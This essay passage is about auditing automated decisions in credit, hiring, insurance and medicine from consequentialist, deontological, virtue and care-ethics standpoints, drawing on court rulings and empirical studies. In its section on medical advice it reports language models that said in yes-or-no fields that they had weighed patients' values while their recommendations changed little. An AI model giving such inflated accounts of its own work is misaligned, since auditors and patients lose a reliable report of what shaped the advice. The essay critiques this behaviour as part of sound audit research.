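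Reasons can also differ between groups even when approval rates are the same. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the effects cancel out. The proposed check calculates how much each feature contributed to each person's result, and trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the explanations differ by group. I would use this to find cases for closer study rather than as proof of unequal treatment. If one group has lower incomes, income will contribute differently to its members' scores even when the bank applies the same rule to everyone.

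### Two European rulings on credit scores

European law gives borrowers a stronger claim to an explanation, though its extent was unclear for years. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Where it allows them on the basis of a contract or consent, people can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. It also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

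The Court of Justice of the European Union settled part of this in two cases. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA would not tell her how it weighted her data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could say it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

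The second case, in February 2025, involved Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to the test of reasons above. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to submit the information to a regulator or court, which will weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

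The SCHUFA ruling makes the number of overrides important evidence for an auditor. A bank whose staff depart from the score in 20% of borderline cases has some basis for saying that people decide. If they depart from it in 1 case in 500, the score is probably the decision, even if the bank's procedures assign that decision to staff. The second ruling moves in the opposite direction from the US retreat from disparate impact, but it concerns a different duty, which is to explain decisions. A European lender could explain every refusal perfectly and still refuse one group far more often than another.

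### When a rule leaves every group worse off

Consequentialists object that rules like these can hurt the people they are supposed to protect. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with screening for type 2 diabetes. Patients generally benefit from a test if their risk is above 1.5%. The paper compares two models based on survey data from 18,000 Americans, one that used race and ethnicity and one that didn't. The race-blind model underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. It gave a 30-year-old Asian patient of a certain weight a risk of 1.15%, below the threshold, when the true figure for such patients was nearly 2%. About 14% of Asian patients would have missed a test that was likely to help them, and 9% of white patients would have had one that was likely to do them more harm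 than good.

Requiring equal screening rates causes a similar problem. A hospital that screened the riskiest 85% of each group would test white patients with a risk of only 1% and turn away Asian patients with a risk of 2.4%.

Requiring equal error rates can work against fairness as well as efficiency. In an example from Liang and Lu, most members of one group need a treatment, most members of another don't, and doctors know only each patient's group. Suppose "most" means 80% in both groups. Treating everyone in the first group and nobody in the second gives 80% of each group the right decision. Under a rule of equal error rates, the doctors must treat the same share of both groups. If they treat half of each, only 50% of each group get the right decision. If they treat everyone, the figures are 80% and 20%. A designer who cares about equal welfare will dislike this rule even more than one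 who cares only about total welfare.

Nilforoshan and colleagues proved a more general result about causal definitions of fairness, including Kusner's. They consider a college that can admit a limited number of applicants, and a set of decision-makers who all want more graduates but differ in how much they value racial diversity. Under fairly mild assumptions, for almost any policy that satisfies these definitions, there is an available alternative that every one of those decision-makers would prefer. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the alternatives produced more graduates and a more diverse class.

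Counterfactual fairness did especially badly because it required the college to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of test scores. In the simulation, race affects test scores in varied ways, so an applicant with any score might have had any other score had she been of another race. Under counterfactual fairness, the chance of the applicant most likely to be admitted must equal the average chance of all the people she might have been. An average can equal the maximum only if all the figures are the same, so everyone must have the same chance.

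The theorem is narrow. "Worse for everyone" refers to every decision-maker with the assumed preferences, not every applicant, since a weak applicant does better in a lottery. In some settings, the result doesn't hold for a less demanding definition based only on how many rejected applicants would have graduated. The lottery also doesn't follow if a change of race would shift every score by the same amount. The theorem doesn't cover the simple rule of leaving race out of the inputs, for which the diabetes study is better evidence.

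### What a defender of the rules can say

A deontologist can accept all these figures. We should expect a moral constraint to lead to worse results at least sometimes, since otherwise we couldn't distinguish it from good business. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues grant that someone could reasonably think it wrong to judge a person by an unchosen group membership, or think that race-based medicine encourages damaging beliefs about innate differences. They object to adopting the rule without examining how much it worsens results. Some common defences of the rule are weaker. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that race can help with prediction even if it is a social category with no biological basis, because a prediction needs only a statistical association.

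The Asian patient who misses her test does pose a problem for the deontologist. If the duty not to use race is owed to her, she can ask why the hospital should keep it when doing so harms her. One answer is that she can release the hospital from the duty. The hospital could explain what using her race would change and let her choose, as it would with any other treatment decision. This wouldn't work for a loan, because every applicant whom the information favoured would offer it, and the bank could infer that it counted against those who didn't.

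Another answer is that using race in this case isn't discrimination. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, use a definition in which discrimination requires treating someone worse because of their group, in a way that generally leaves the group worse off or comes from hostility or contempt. A white patient who is spared a pointless test has not been treated worse. Loi and Heitz use the same definition to argue that scores that mean different things for different groups are unfair in some settings and harmless in others. An auditor who adopts this view has to look at some of the consequences to decide whether a rule has been broken, even though the rule itself is a duty.

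The rule against using race may also reduce accuracy less than its critics expect. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) tested equations that predict healthy lung function, with and without an adjustment for race. In a large British database, the adjustment reduced the average error for Asian people by 48% when the equation also used height. When the researchers applied the same equations to a US survey, the adjustment increased the error by 2% for Asian people and by 22% for Hispanic people, whom the equations had to class as "Other". One likely reason is that "Asian" covers different populations in the two countries. A hospital that says it needs to adjust for race should therefore show that the adjustment improves predictions for its own patients.

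## Finding judgements of character

A lender can leave race and sex out of its model, give true reasons for every refusal, and still treat late payers as bad people. Virtue ethics raises two separate questions about such a lender: whether its system judges applicants' character, and whether its staff can still use good judgement. A bank can do well on one and badly on the other. Its loan officers might approve whatever the software recommends, even though the software ignores character. At another bank, the software might rate every applicant's honesty, but experienced officers weigh the rating against other evidence.

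### Character in credit, hiring and medicine

American lenders judged character long before they had credit scores. *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019) describes how agents for the first consumer credit bureaus asked around about people's drinking and gambling. Credit managers in department stores interviewed applicants and noted how they dressed, reasoning that someone who can repay may still choose not to. In the 1930s some retailers began to award points for facts such as occupation and home ownership, partly because they thought these indicated moral fibre.

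Modern scores depend mainly on records of borrowing and repayment, which the industry presents as people's own choices. But lenders still judge character when they interpret the data. Credit-scoring executives have suggested that people with worse grades take their debts less seriously, and that someone who cancels a prepaid phone may be trying to disappear. Some models factor in whether applicants fill in forms in capital letters. Some lenders also give people without a credit history a psychometric questionnaire about matters such as planning and honesty. Lenders that predict profit, however, have moved away from judging character. For example, Kiviat quotes a textbook whose ideal customer "misses the odd payment but does not default".

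Employers can buy personality scores. The best-studied traits are the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Other products use DiSC, which covers dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness, although the DiSC website doesn't recommend it for screening applicants. An employer could rank applicants by predicted steadiness and discard all but the top 25 before anyone reads a CV. Some developers try to score honesty. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) presents a system that uses facial expressions and head movements to judge whether applicants are promoting themselves honestly.

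In medicine, judgements of character are usually about *adherence*, how reliably a patient follows treatment. In 2011 the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac launched a score that predicts whether patients will take their medicines, using facts such as whether they own a car. Judgements can also be about lifestyle. Many transplant programmes have required people with alcohol-related liver disease to stop drinking for six months before joining the waiting list. Doctors have defended this as a way to predict relapse and give the liver time to recover. The rule also fits the view that people who damaged their own livers are less deserving of a new one.

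### How a prediction becomes a verdict

*The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (Kiviat, 2019) examines a long argument among American policymakers over car insurers' use of credit scores to set prices, which began in the early 1990s. Kiviat analysed more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings, many from public hearings. Insurers appealed to *actuarial fairness*, the principle that drivers should pay according to what insurers expect them to cost. Within a few years most regulators accepted that low scores predicted claims, but many still wanted to know why they did.

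Insurers argued that careless people both pay their debts late and drive badly. If so, a low credit score indicates a fault and the higher price looks deserved. Others pointed out that the scores predict claims, not accidents. A driver with savings can pay to repair a small dent herself, while one on the minimum wage has to claim. On this theory, low income explains both the low score and the claim, and the insurer is penalising people for being poor. Both theories fit the correlation between scores and claims. Which one is true doesn't matter for actuarial fairness, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether drivers deserve the higher price.

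Policymakers also asked why people had low scores. Under a model law that 29 states adopted in whole or in part, insurers should make exceptions for circumstances including serious illness, divorce, involuntary job loss and the death of a close relative. The law also treats several mortgage enquiries within 30 days as one, because comparing lenders is sensible. A Michigan legislator complained that grandparents who had always paid cash would pay more for insurance because they had never borrowed.

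These objections rarely led to a ban. Kiviat found only two bans that passed after extended legislative debate, one for car insurance in Massachusetts and one for home insurance in Maryland. A ban ends the discount for high scores as well as the penalty for low ones, and policymakers had said little about whether people with high scores deserved their discounts.

The public makes similar distinctions. In a nationally representative survey reported in Kiviat's *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Americans judged some types of data much fairer to use than others, even when told that the data predicted claims or loan defaults.

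Insurers have continued to look for evidence of carelessness. United Policyholders' *Insurers Say Data Shows Low Credit Scores Predict Risky Driver Behaviors* (2024) describes an industry paper that used driving data to link low credit scores with hard braking and acceleration. The paper also linked these habits with being unmarried, having less education and selling real estate. Carelessness may not explain all of this, since someone who drives between appointments in city traffic probably has to brake hard more often. An insurer that has data on how a person drives also has less need to infer it from their credit score.

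A prediction becomes a judgement of character when the deployer treats the result as what the person deserves. An auditor can look for this in training manuals and letters that describe applicants as "responsible" or "reliable", and in decisions that the predictions don't explain.

### Whether the score measures a trait

The auditor should first list every input that could stand for a character trait, along with other possible explanations for each. Two missed payments might suggest unreliability or a stay in hospital. A patient might have missed a clinic appointment because they had no transport, and an applicant might have a gap in their CV because they were caring for a parent.

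If a vendor claims to score a trait directly, the next step is to check that the score measures something. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, tested two products, Humantic AI and Crystal, that predict personality from CVs and online profiles. They recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects, who supplied 89 CVs and 92 LinkedIn addresses. The researchers then changed things that shouldn't affect personality, such as the file format, and calculated how well the two sets of scores agreed. They adopted a standard from psychological testing, under which a correlation of 0.90 is the bare minimum for decisions about individuals and 0.95 is desirable. The table gives the range across traits:

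| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the CV | 0.822 to 0.918 | 0.982 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of the CV | 0.233 to 0.526 | −0.310 to 0.297 |
| Same CV, scored a month later | No change | 0.962 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |

Suppose an employer keeps the top half of applicants on a trait whose scores follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.90 between the two versions, about 86% of the applicants it kept using one version would also be kept using the other. With 0.233, Crystal's figure for dominance, only about 58% would be, compared with 50% if the second selection were random.

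A few people's steadiness scores in Crystal roughly doubled or halved when they submitted a PDF instead of plain text. Humantic AI linked email addresses to LinkedIn profiles, so it produced a full personality profile from a page containing only a linked address.

The second row for Humantic AI covers only the 27 people whose CVs didn't mention LinkedIn. Some people in the last row had probably edited their profiles. The students were also a narrow group, and both products may have changed since 2021. But the audit needed no cooperation from the vendors and cost about \$3,000 in subscriptions, so an employer could repeat it before buying.

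Unstable scores remain a problem. For *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, the campaigning charity Privacy International submitted identical CVs to identical job listings on two recruitment platforms, which scored the match between CV and job rather than personality. The scores varied on both platforms, and on one they varied enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection.

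Even a perfectly stable score might measure the wrong thing, so the auditor has to compare it with an established measure of the trait. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' judgements from interviews of 518 adults with the results of a short Big Five questionnaire. Every correlation was below 0.26. GPT-4.1 Mini did best on conscientiousness, at 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between people. The 518 people weren't applying for jobs, and the models were much weaker than the best ones now available. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a better result, an average correlation of 0.37, from a model developed on over 3 million job-interview transcripts, but even that is a poor basis for deciding about one person.

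Human ratings aren't always a good standard either. In *AVI-Personality* (2026), observers of video interviews agreed fairly well on how extraverted people were (reliability of 0.76 to 0.88), but less well on how they performed in the interview (0.38 to 0.58). A model trained on such ratings could get good at recognising outgoing people without learning much about who can do the job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends testing scores against later performance at work and against a strong existing method such as a structured interview.

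### When an applicant hasn't shown a quality

An applicant who doesn't mention checking her work hasn't shown that she is careless. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, designed an interview-scoring procedure that treats missing evidence differently from negative evidence. It recommends against an applicant only if the model classifies a passage quoted from her answers as evidence of poor practice, and recommends advancing her only if there is a supporting quotation for each of three criteria. It defers in all other cases, and also when rewording an answer without changing its substance changes the result.

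In the final test, on 216 invented answers, this procedure made a recommendation in 85% of cases, and 3.8% of those recommendations disagreed with the reference judgements. A simpler version, which separated missing from negative evidence but didn't check quotations or rewordings, made a recommendation in 93% of cases, and 4.5% of those disagreed. The rewording check deferred 11 extra cases, ten of which had recommendations that matched the reference judgements. An AI model helped to produce the reference judgements, so the percentages don't show how well either version would choose staff.

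An auditor can test the system with the same three kinds of answer: one that shows good practice, one that shows bad practice and one that shows neither. If the system rejects applicants who give the third kind as often as those who give the second, it is treating a lack of evidence as a fault.

### Holding the prediction fixed

An earlier test compared two applicants with the same predicted risk, only one of whom had volunteered a mistake in her file. The auditor can run a similar test on ordinary credit data. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted risk of 8%, one because she missed two payments and the other because her debts are high, although she has always paid on time. If the bank charges the first 14% interest and the second 12%, it may be charging extra for perceived irresponsibility. Before concluding this, the auditor has to rule out a commercial reason, such as the cost of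 chasing late payers.

In transplant decisions, the auditor can compare two patients with the same predicted survival, one whose liver disease was caused by alcohol and one whose disease was inherited. If the hospital consistently gives priority to the patient with the inherited disease, it is weighing something other than predicted survival, most likely blame.

The last step is to find out whether the system excuses people for their circumstances. The list of exceptions in the insurance law provides ready-made cases. The auditor can make copies of a loan file with two missed payments and give the cause as illness in one, redundancy in another and forgetfulness in a third. If the system has no field for the cause, it can't excuse anyone, and the auditor has to check whether loan officers do.

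A bank may accept an excuse for commercial reasons. But suppose its records show that people who missed two payments later default 11% of the time, whether or not they had been ill. The bank gains \$600 on a repaid loan and loses \$6,000 on a default, as before, so it should expect to lose \$126 on each of these loans. If it refuses most of these applicants but approves those who were ill, it is accepting that loss to avoid penalising them for bad luck.

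The bank might also be acting out of sympathy. To distinguish sympathy from a judgement about blame, the auditor can compare two applicants with the same injury and the same predicted risk, one hit by a car while crossing the road and the other hurt while driving drunk. A bank that responds only to hardship will treat them alike, while one that judges what people deserve will excuse only the first.

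### Why virtue ethics rejects most trait scores

A system that passes all these tests could measure a personality trait accurately without measuring virtue. Extraversion isn't a virtue, and a conscientious person may work carefully for bad ends. Virtue also depends on a person's reasons, which a repayment record, a CV or a single interview can hardly show. Most virtue ethicists would therefore reject nearly all trait scores as measures of virtue.

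Honesty scores have an additional problem because the system that analyses applicants' faces relied on the applicants' own reports of how far they had deceived the interviewer. Applicants who exaggerated therefore count as deceptive if they admit it but can count as honest if they deny it.

An auditor who finds a score for a trait such as steadiness can report that the employer prefers applicants whom its software rates as steady, and cite any evidence that the rating predicts good work.

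### Whether staff still exercise judgement

Virtue ethics applies more to the people who make the decisions. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2015) compares moral skills with the craft skills that machinists lost to factory automation. She argues that people need moral skills to develop practical wisdom, and that technology can take away their chances to practise them. She thinks technology could also help people improve these skills, but that market and cultural forces don't currently favour this. *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (Vallor, 2017) adds that machine expertise, or the appearance of it, will be an increasingly attractive substitute for human wisdom at work.

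The philosopher Charles Ess distinguishes losing a skill from never having the chance to acquire it. The second may matter more in a bank. A loan officer with twenty years of experience can probably recognise a misleading file, but a new officer who sees only scores may never learn how.

There is little direct evidence of *moral* deskilling, but there is some evidence that clinical skill declines. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at Polish clinics found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and spotting growths is a different skill from the moral one of knowing when to make an exception.

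Experiments show more clearly that people defer to AI recommendations. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of their readings were correct. When it was wrong, the figure was about 20% for the least experienced readers and 46% for the most experienced. In hiring, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people AI recommendations that favoured candidates of one race. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90% of the time.

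Staff don't always defer to scores. Kiviat cites a 2007 study by Moulton, which found that lenders often asked for the story behind a low credit score. The doctors in the health-cost study could also look beyond the score, but they corrected only a small part of its bias.

An auditor can test for deference by giving officers files with deliberately wrong scores. Half the officers see the score first, and the other half record their own view before they see it. If the first group agrees with the wrong scores much more often, the score is replacing their judgement. The bank could then reduce the problem by having all officers record their view before they see the score.

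The number of overrides doesn't show whether they were wise, so the auditor should compare their outcomes with the model's predictions. Suppose officers approve 400 loans that the model gave a 12% risk of default, so that about 48 should default. If only 28 do, the officers have noticed something the model missed. If 70 do, the officers would have done better to follow the model. The auditor should also read the officers' reasons, because an officer who approved a loan out of favouritism may have been lucky.

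Developers exercise judgement too. Catapang associates virtue with continuing education, ethics boards drawn from several disciplines, and documents that encourage engineers to reflect on their models. A company can set up a board and ignore it, so minutes showing that the board delayed or changed a product would be better evidence than the board's existence.

### Protection from bad judges

Defenders of scoring reply that most decision-makers aren't wise, and that a consistent rule protects people from those who are prejudiced, tired or easily charmed. The credit managers who noted how applicants dressed were using their judgement, and so were the lenders who required a husband's permission before a woman could borrow. In Moulton's study, lenders who looked into the reasons for low scores also took politeness and punctuality as signs of good character, which probably helped applicants whose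 manners resembled their own.

There is good evidence for this reply in hiring. In 2018 Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li published a study of 15 companies that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often overrode the test hired people who left sooner. Those managers may have valued something other than how long people stayed, but the study found little sign that they were choosing more productive workers instead.

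Consistency doesn't help if the rule is bad. In one points system from before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, white applicants got 7 points for their race, Hispanic applicants 4 and Black applicants none. A clerk who applied it consistently would have discriminated against every Black applicant. Any general rule will also fit some cases badly, which is why Aristotle thought a good judge must sometimes correct the law.

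A bank can use a rule for ordinary files and let officers depart from it if they record their reasons. The auditor should then examine the exceptions as closely as the rule. If officers excuse missed payments after a hospital stay for 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants with similar files, the exceptions have let the officers' prejudices back into the bank's decisions.

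## Testing for attention to particular needs

A loan officer can excuse missed payments after a hospital stay only if she knows about the stay. If the application form has no space to mention it, she will learn about it on appeal or not at all. To apply care ethics, an auditor checks whether a deployer can find out what a particular person needs, and whether anyone then acts on it.

### Four elements and four checks

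Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, divides care into four phases, each with a matching element: noticing a need (attentiveness), taking responsibility for meeting it (responsibility), doing the work (competence), and finding out how well the work met the need (responsiveness). An auditor can turn each phase into a question about a deployer's records.

| Element | What the auditor asks | Evidence that it is missing |
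|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Can people say what matters to them before the decision? | The form has no field for it, or nobody reads the field |
| Responsibility | Who has to act on the answer, and for how long? | The deployer and its software supplier refer people to each other |
| Competence | Does the decision change in a way that meets the need? | Everyone who asks gets the same standard offer |
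| Responsiveness | Does anyone check the result with the person and correct it? | Staff close the file when the letter goes out |

A sympathetic officer who arranges the wrong help hasn't met the need, so care requires competence. This is easy to overlook because care sounds like a matter of attitude. Randall (2018), in *Values in Good Caring Relations*, criticises Held for leaving competence off her list of the values of care.

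Tronto also lists warning signs of bad institutional care, some of which are useful in interviews. For example, the organisation assumes it already knows what people need, it ignores their opinions because they aren't experts, or staff feel they are caring for people in spite of its rules. She considers customer satisfaction surveys a poor substitute for these interviews, because satisfying consumers may not be the same as caring for them adequately.

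### Moral distance and relational ethics

The business ethicists Carolina Villegas-Galaviz and Kirsten Martin explain why automated systems may do badly on these checks. They use the term *moral distance* for a separation between decision-makers and the people they affect that makes harm easier to ignore. Some of it is distance in space, time or culture. For example, only about one student in twenty gets the top grade in Spain, so a university that converts foreign grades by a fixed scale can underrate Spanish applicants. The rest is bureaucratic and comes from hierarchy, long processes in which each person does a small part, and rigid attachment to rules.

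Their main example is Amazon, which used software to rate delivery drivers and dismiss them by email. A manager who had driven the same routes might have understood what the data meant, and would have had to speak to a driver before firing him.

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin accept that distance can make decisions more impartial. To offset its disadvantages, they want developers and deployers to consider people's relationships, circumstances, vulnerability and voice. But they warn that these ideas would not work as a set of principles to tick off, and the warning also applies to the four checks above. A bank can pass the first check just by adding a comment box to its form, so the checks are more reliable for finding that care is missing than for confirming that it is present.

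In *Algorithmic injustice*, Birhane (2021) focuses more on groups and power than on individual cases. Her *relational ethics* draws on Black feminist thought and on ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become who they are through their relations with others. She argues that marginalised people suffer most from algorithmic systems and are best placed to recognise the harm, so any remedy should start with them. She would ask what a tool is for and who benefits from it before trying to make it statistically fair.

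Birhane also wants data scientists to understand a pattern before they use it to predict. Suppose a bank's model learns that people who miss payments in winter are more likely to default. The bank could refuse them loans, or it could ask why and discover that many do seasonal work. A loan with larger payments in summer might then suit both the bank and the borrowers.

She doesn't offer a list of solutions, and she admits that designers and communities may both be unable to see some indirect harms. An auditor can still follow her advice by asking rejected applicants to help write the test cases. They may think of circumstances that the bank's staff have never encountered.

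### Hardship arrangements in lending

Lenders have procedures for borrowers who struggle to repay. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority requires them to treat customers in arrears with forbearance, which can mean accepting smaller payments or suspending interest. An auditor can submit invented hardship requests to the lender's system and use the lender's records to trace how real ones were handled.

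Suppose a borrower owes \$300 a month but can pay only \$100 a month for the next six months because she is ill. The bank's software offers everyone in difficulty a three-month break. If she saves \$100 a month during the break, she will have \$600 towards the \$900 due over the following three months, leaving her \$300 short. The bank noticed the problem and changed its decision, but it failed on competence because she needed six months of payments at \$100.

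The auditor can test responsibility by asking for the name of the person who must act if the arrangement breaks down, and responsiveness by checking how borrowers fared later. If 45 of 100 borrowers are behind again within six months, the arrangements aren't working well, even if the bank recorded all 100 cases as resolved.

A bank can pass all these checks for commercial reasons. If it expects to recover \$5,000 through an arrangement and \$4,000 by selling the debt to a collector, profit explains why it offers one. An arrangement that brings in \$4,000 when a collector would pay \$4,200 is better evidence of concern for the borrower, unless a regulator required it.

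### Adjustments for disabled applicants

In hiring, the law already requires some attention to particular needs. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, employers must make reasonable accommodations for qualified applicants with disabilities, unless this would cause the business undue hardship. An automated assessment can make an accommodation ineffective even when the employer sincerely agreed to it.

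Suppose an applicant who uses a screen reader gets 30 minutes for a reasoning test instead of 20. She uses all 30 minutes, another applicant finishes in 20, and both answer 24 questions correctly. If the software deducts half a point for each minute after the twentieth, she scores 19 and he scores 24. The auditor can detect this by submitting the same answers twice, once with the standard timing and once with the approved extra time, and checking that the scores match. A second pair of submissions should differ only in whether the applicant asked for an adjustment, because a system that marks people down for asking will discourage them from doing so.

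The auditor should also check when applicants learn what the test involves. Someone who stammers can't ask for an alternative to a recorded interview if she only learns about the recording when the interview starts. If she then writes to the employer and the employer sends her to the supplier, nobody has taken responsibility for her request.

A simple way to follow up is to compare completion rates. If 95% of all applicants finish the test but only 70% of those with adjustments do, the employer should find out why before treating the unfinished tests as failures.

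### A test of medical advice

Doctors and patients are supposed to decide together, with the doctor contributing the evidence and the patient her values. Birch and his colleagues wanted those values to affect the cut-off for a biopsy. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tests whether a patient's values affect the treatment a language model recommends.

Basu used two short cases based on the notes of care workers for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no regular doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case came in 13 versions. One included no preference, and the other 12 added a statement from the patient, with two opposite statements on each of six subjects:

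- hearing every option or leaving the choice to the doctor
- quality or length of life
- risk
- the burden of treatment
- cost
- natural or conventional treatment

Four models received every version once, which made 104 trials. Each model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu calculated three main measures from these ratings:

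- The *default orientation* is the model's average rating when the patient states no preference.
- The *sensitivity index* is the size of the change from that default, divided by 4, the largest possible change. If $A_0$ is the default and $A_c$ the rating after statement $c$, the index is $|A_c - A_0|/4$. A fall from 4 to 3 gives 0.25.
- *Directional agreement* is the share of statements that moved the rating the expected way. Basu counted only the eight statements with an obvious direction, such as "I prefer the safest option".

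| Model | Default orientation | Average sensitivity index | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 |

Every readable response to a stated preference included a statement that the model had acknowledged the patient's values, but the ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. Basu describes this as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but by the paper's own index it is 13% to 27%.

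The perfect acknowledgement rate is weak evidence of attention. The models were instructed to take stated values into account, and each then filled in a yes-or-no field about whether it had. An auditor should give such self-reports little weight.

Small changes in the ratings are not necessarily a fault either, because a model whose default already suits the patient has no reason to change its advice. Claude and Gemini started at 2, so a patient who wanted less treatment could lower their ratings by only one point. In five cases across the two models, the rating stayed the same when it was expected to change. In four of those, the patient had asked an already cautious model for something cheaper, gentler or more natural.

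Comparing a model's ratings for patients with opposite wishes avoids much of this problem. In Basu's figures, Gemini's ratings for a patient who put long life first and one who put quality of life first differed by 2 points. The gap was 2.5 points for Claude, 3 for DeepSeek and at most 1.5 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 therefore responded least to the patient's wishes on this comparison, although Gemini has the lowest average index of the four.

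The average index also includes four statements that Basu didn't expect to affect how aggressive the treatment was. For example, a patient who asks to hear all the options should get a longer list, but the request shouldn't make the treatment more aggressive.

Basu tested six changes to GPT-5.2's instructions, using only the heart case. Asking the model to score each option against several criteria, or to report its default values first, raised directional agreement from four statements to five. Asking it to list the patient's values before answering slightly lowered the sensitivity index. None of the differences was statistically significant.

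The experiment is a pilot, with two cases and one run of each version. No clinician checked whether a recommendation rated 4 was more aggressive than one rated 3, and the models now have successors. Basu plans a larger experiment with 20 to 30 cases, repeated runs and clinicians who judge the recommendations without knowing which model or condition produced them.

### What larger studies add

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest check on Basu's result. The researchers had a language model draft dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each, and physicians reviewed the drafts, edited some and kept 50. In one experiment, the researchers reversed phrases that carried a value, such as which treatment the patient preferred, and gave the altered cases to three models, running each version ten times. The recommendation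 differed from the model's usual choice in 23% of runs, compared with 3% when they repeated the original case and under 9% when they only reworded the phrases.

This supports Basu's finding that models respond to what patients want but often keep the same advice. It doesn't show how often they should have changed it, because some of the reversed phrases concerned other values, and a patient's preference may not settle a case where the law or another person's safety also matters. Chandak and colleagues also found that the models' explanations usually discussed values on both sides, even though the models' choices hardly varied when the same case was repeated. As in Basu's experiment, an auditor would learn little about the decision from the model's mention of a patient's wish.

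Some of the change may come from the patient speaking in her own words rather than from her wishes. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared models' advice on brain aneurysms with the decisions of a team of specialists. ChatGPT leaned towards intervention however the researchers presented the case. Gemini did so when they described the patient in the third person, but not when the patient told the story. Claude showed no significant lean. The control version in Basu's test contained no words from the patient, so an auditor repeating that test should add a version in which she says something irrelevant, such as who drove her to the clinic.

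Better instructions can help, at least on familiar cases. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) gave three older models 44 yes-or-no questions about patient autonomy. The models matched the majority view of five physicians on 22 to 27 questions at first, and on 38 to 40 after the researchers refined the instructions. But the researchers tested the new instructions on the same 44 questions they had used to refine them, so the improvement might not carry over to new patients.

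Doctors miss patients' wishes too. In *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, a study of advanced pancreatic cancer, clinicians' preferred treatment usually matched the wishes of patients who wanted drug treatment, but it matched much less often for patients who wanted supportive care alone. The study probably included few patients for whom supportive care was clearly the right choice, which may have affected the comparison. A hospital should still measure how well its doctors respond to patients' wishes before deciding that a model responds inadequately.

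### People who don't ask

A process that responds to requests will favour people who make them. Suppose 100 borrowers in each of two groups fall ill. In the first group 60 ask for help, but in the second only 20 do, perhaps because the others expect a refusal or don't speak the bank's language well. If the bank grants 80% of requests from each group, an auditor who looks only at requests will find equal treatment, even though the bank helps 48 people in the first group and 16 in the second.

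A care ethicist can reply that attentiveness means looking for need, and that waiting for requests is a failure of care. The bank could contact every borrower whose payment fails and offer an interpreter. The auditor should then compare the number of people helped with an estimate of how many needed help. However, a bank that searches people's spending for signs of illness invades their privacy, whereas it already has to know when a payment fails.

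Even people who ask may not ask for enough. Tronto warns that the needs disadvantaged people express can be distorted, so staff should discuss a request before approving it.

### Equal treatment

Care also seems to conflict with treating people equally. Carse (1991) summarises Gilligan's care perspective as one in which impartiality is not essential to morality. That may be reasonable between friends, but few people would accept it from a bank. Tronto calls the danger *parochialism*, a preference for helping those closest to us.

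The usual reply is that equal treatment doesn't require identical treatment. Two borrowers with different needs can get different arrangements under the same standard, as long as both had a fair chance to explain their situations. An auditor can check this by changing only the borrower's name or background on a hardship request and comparing the offers.

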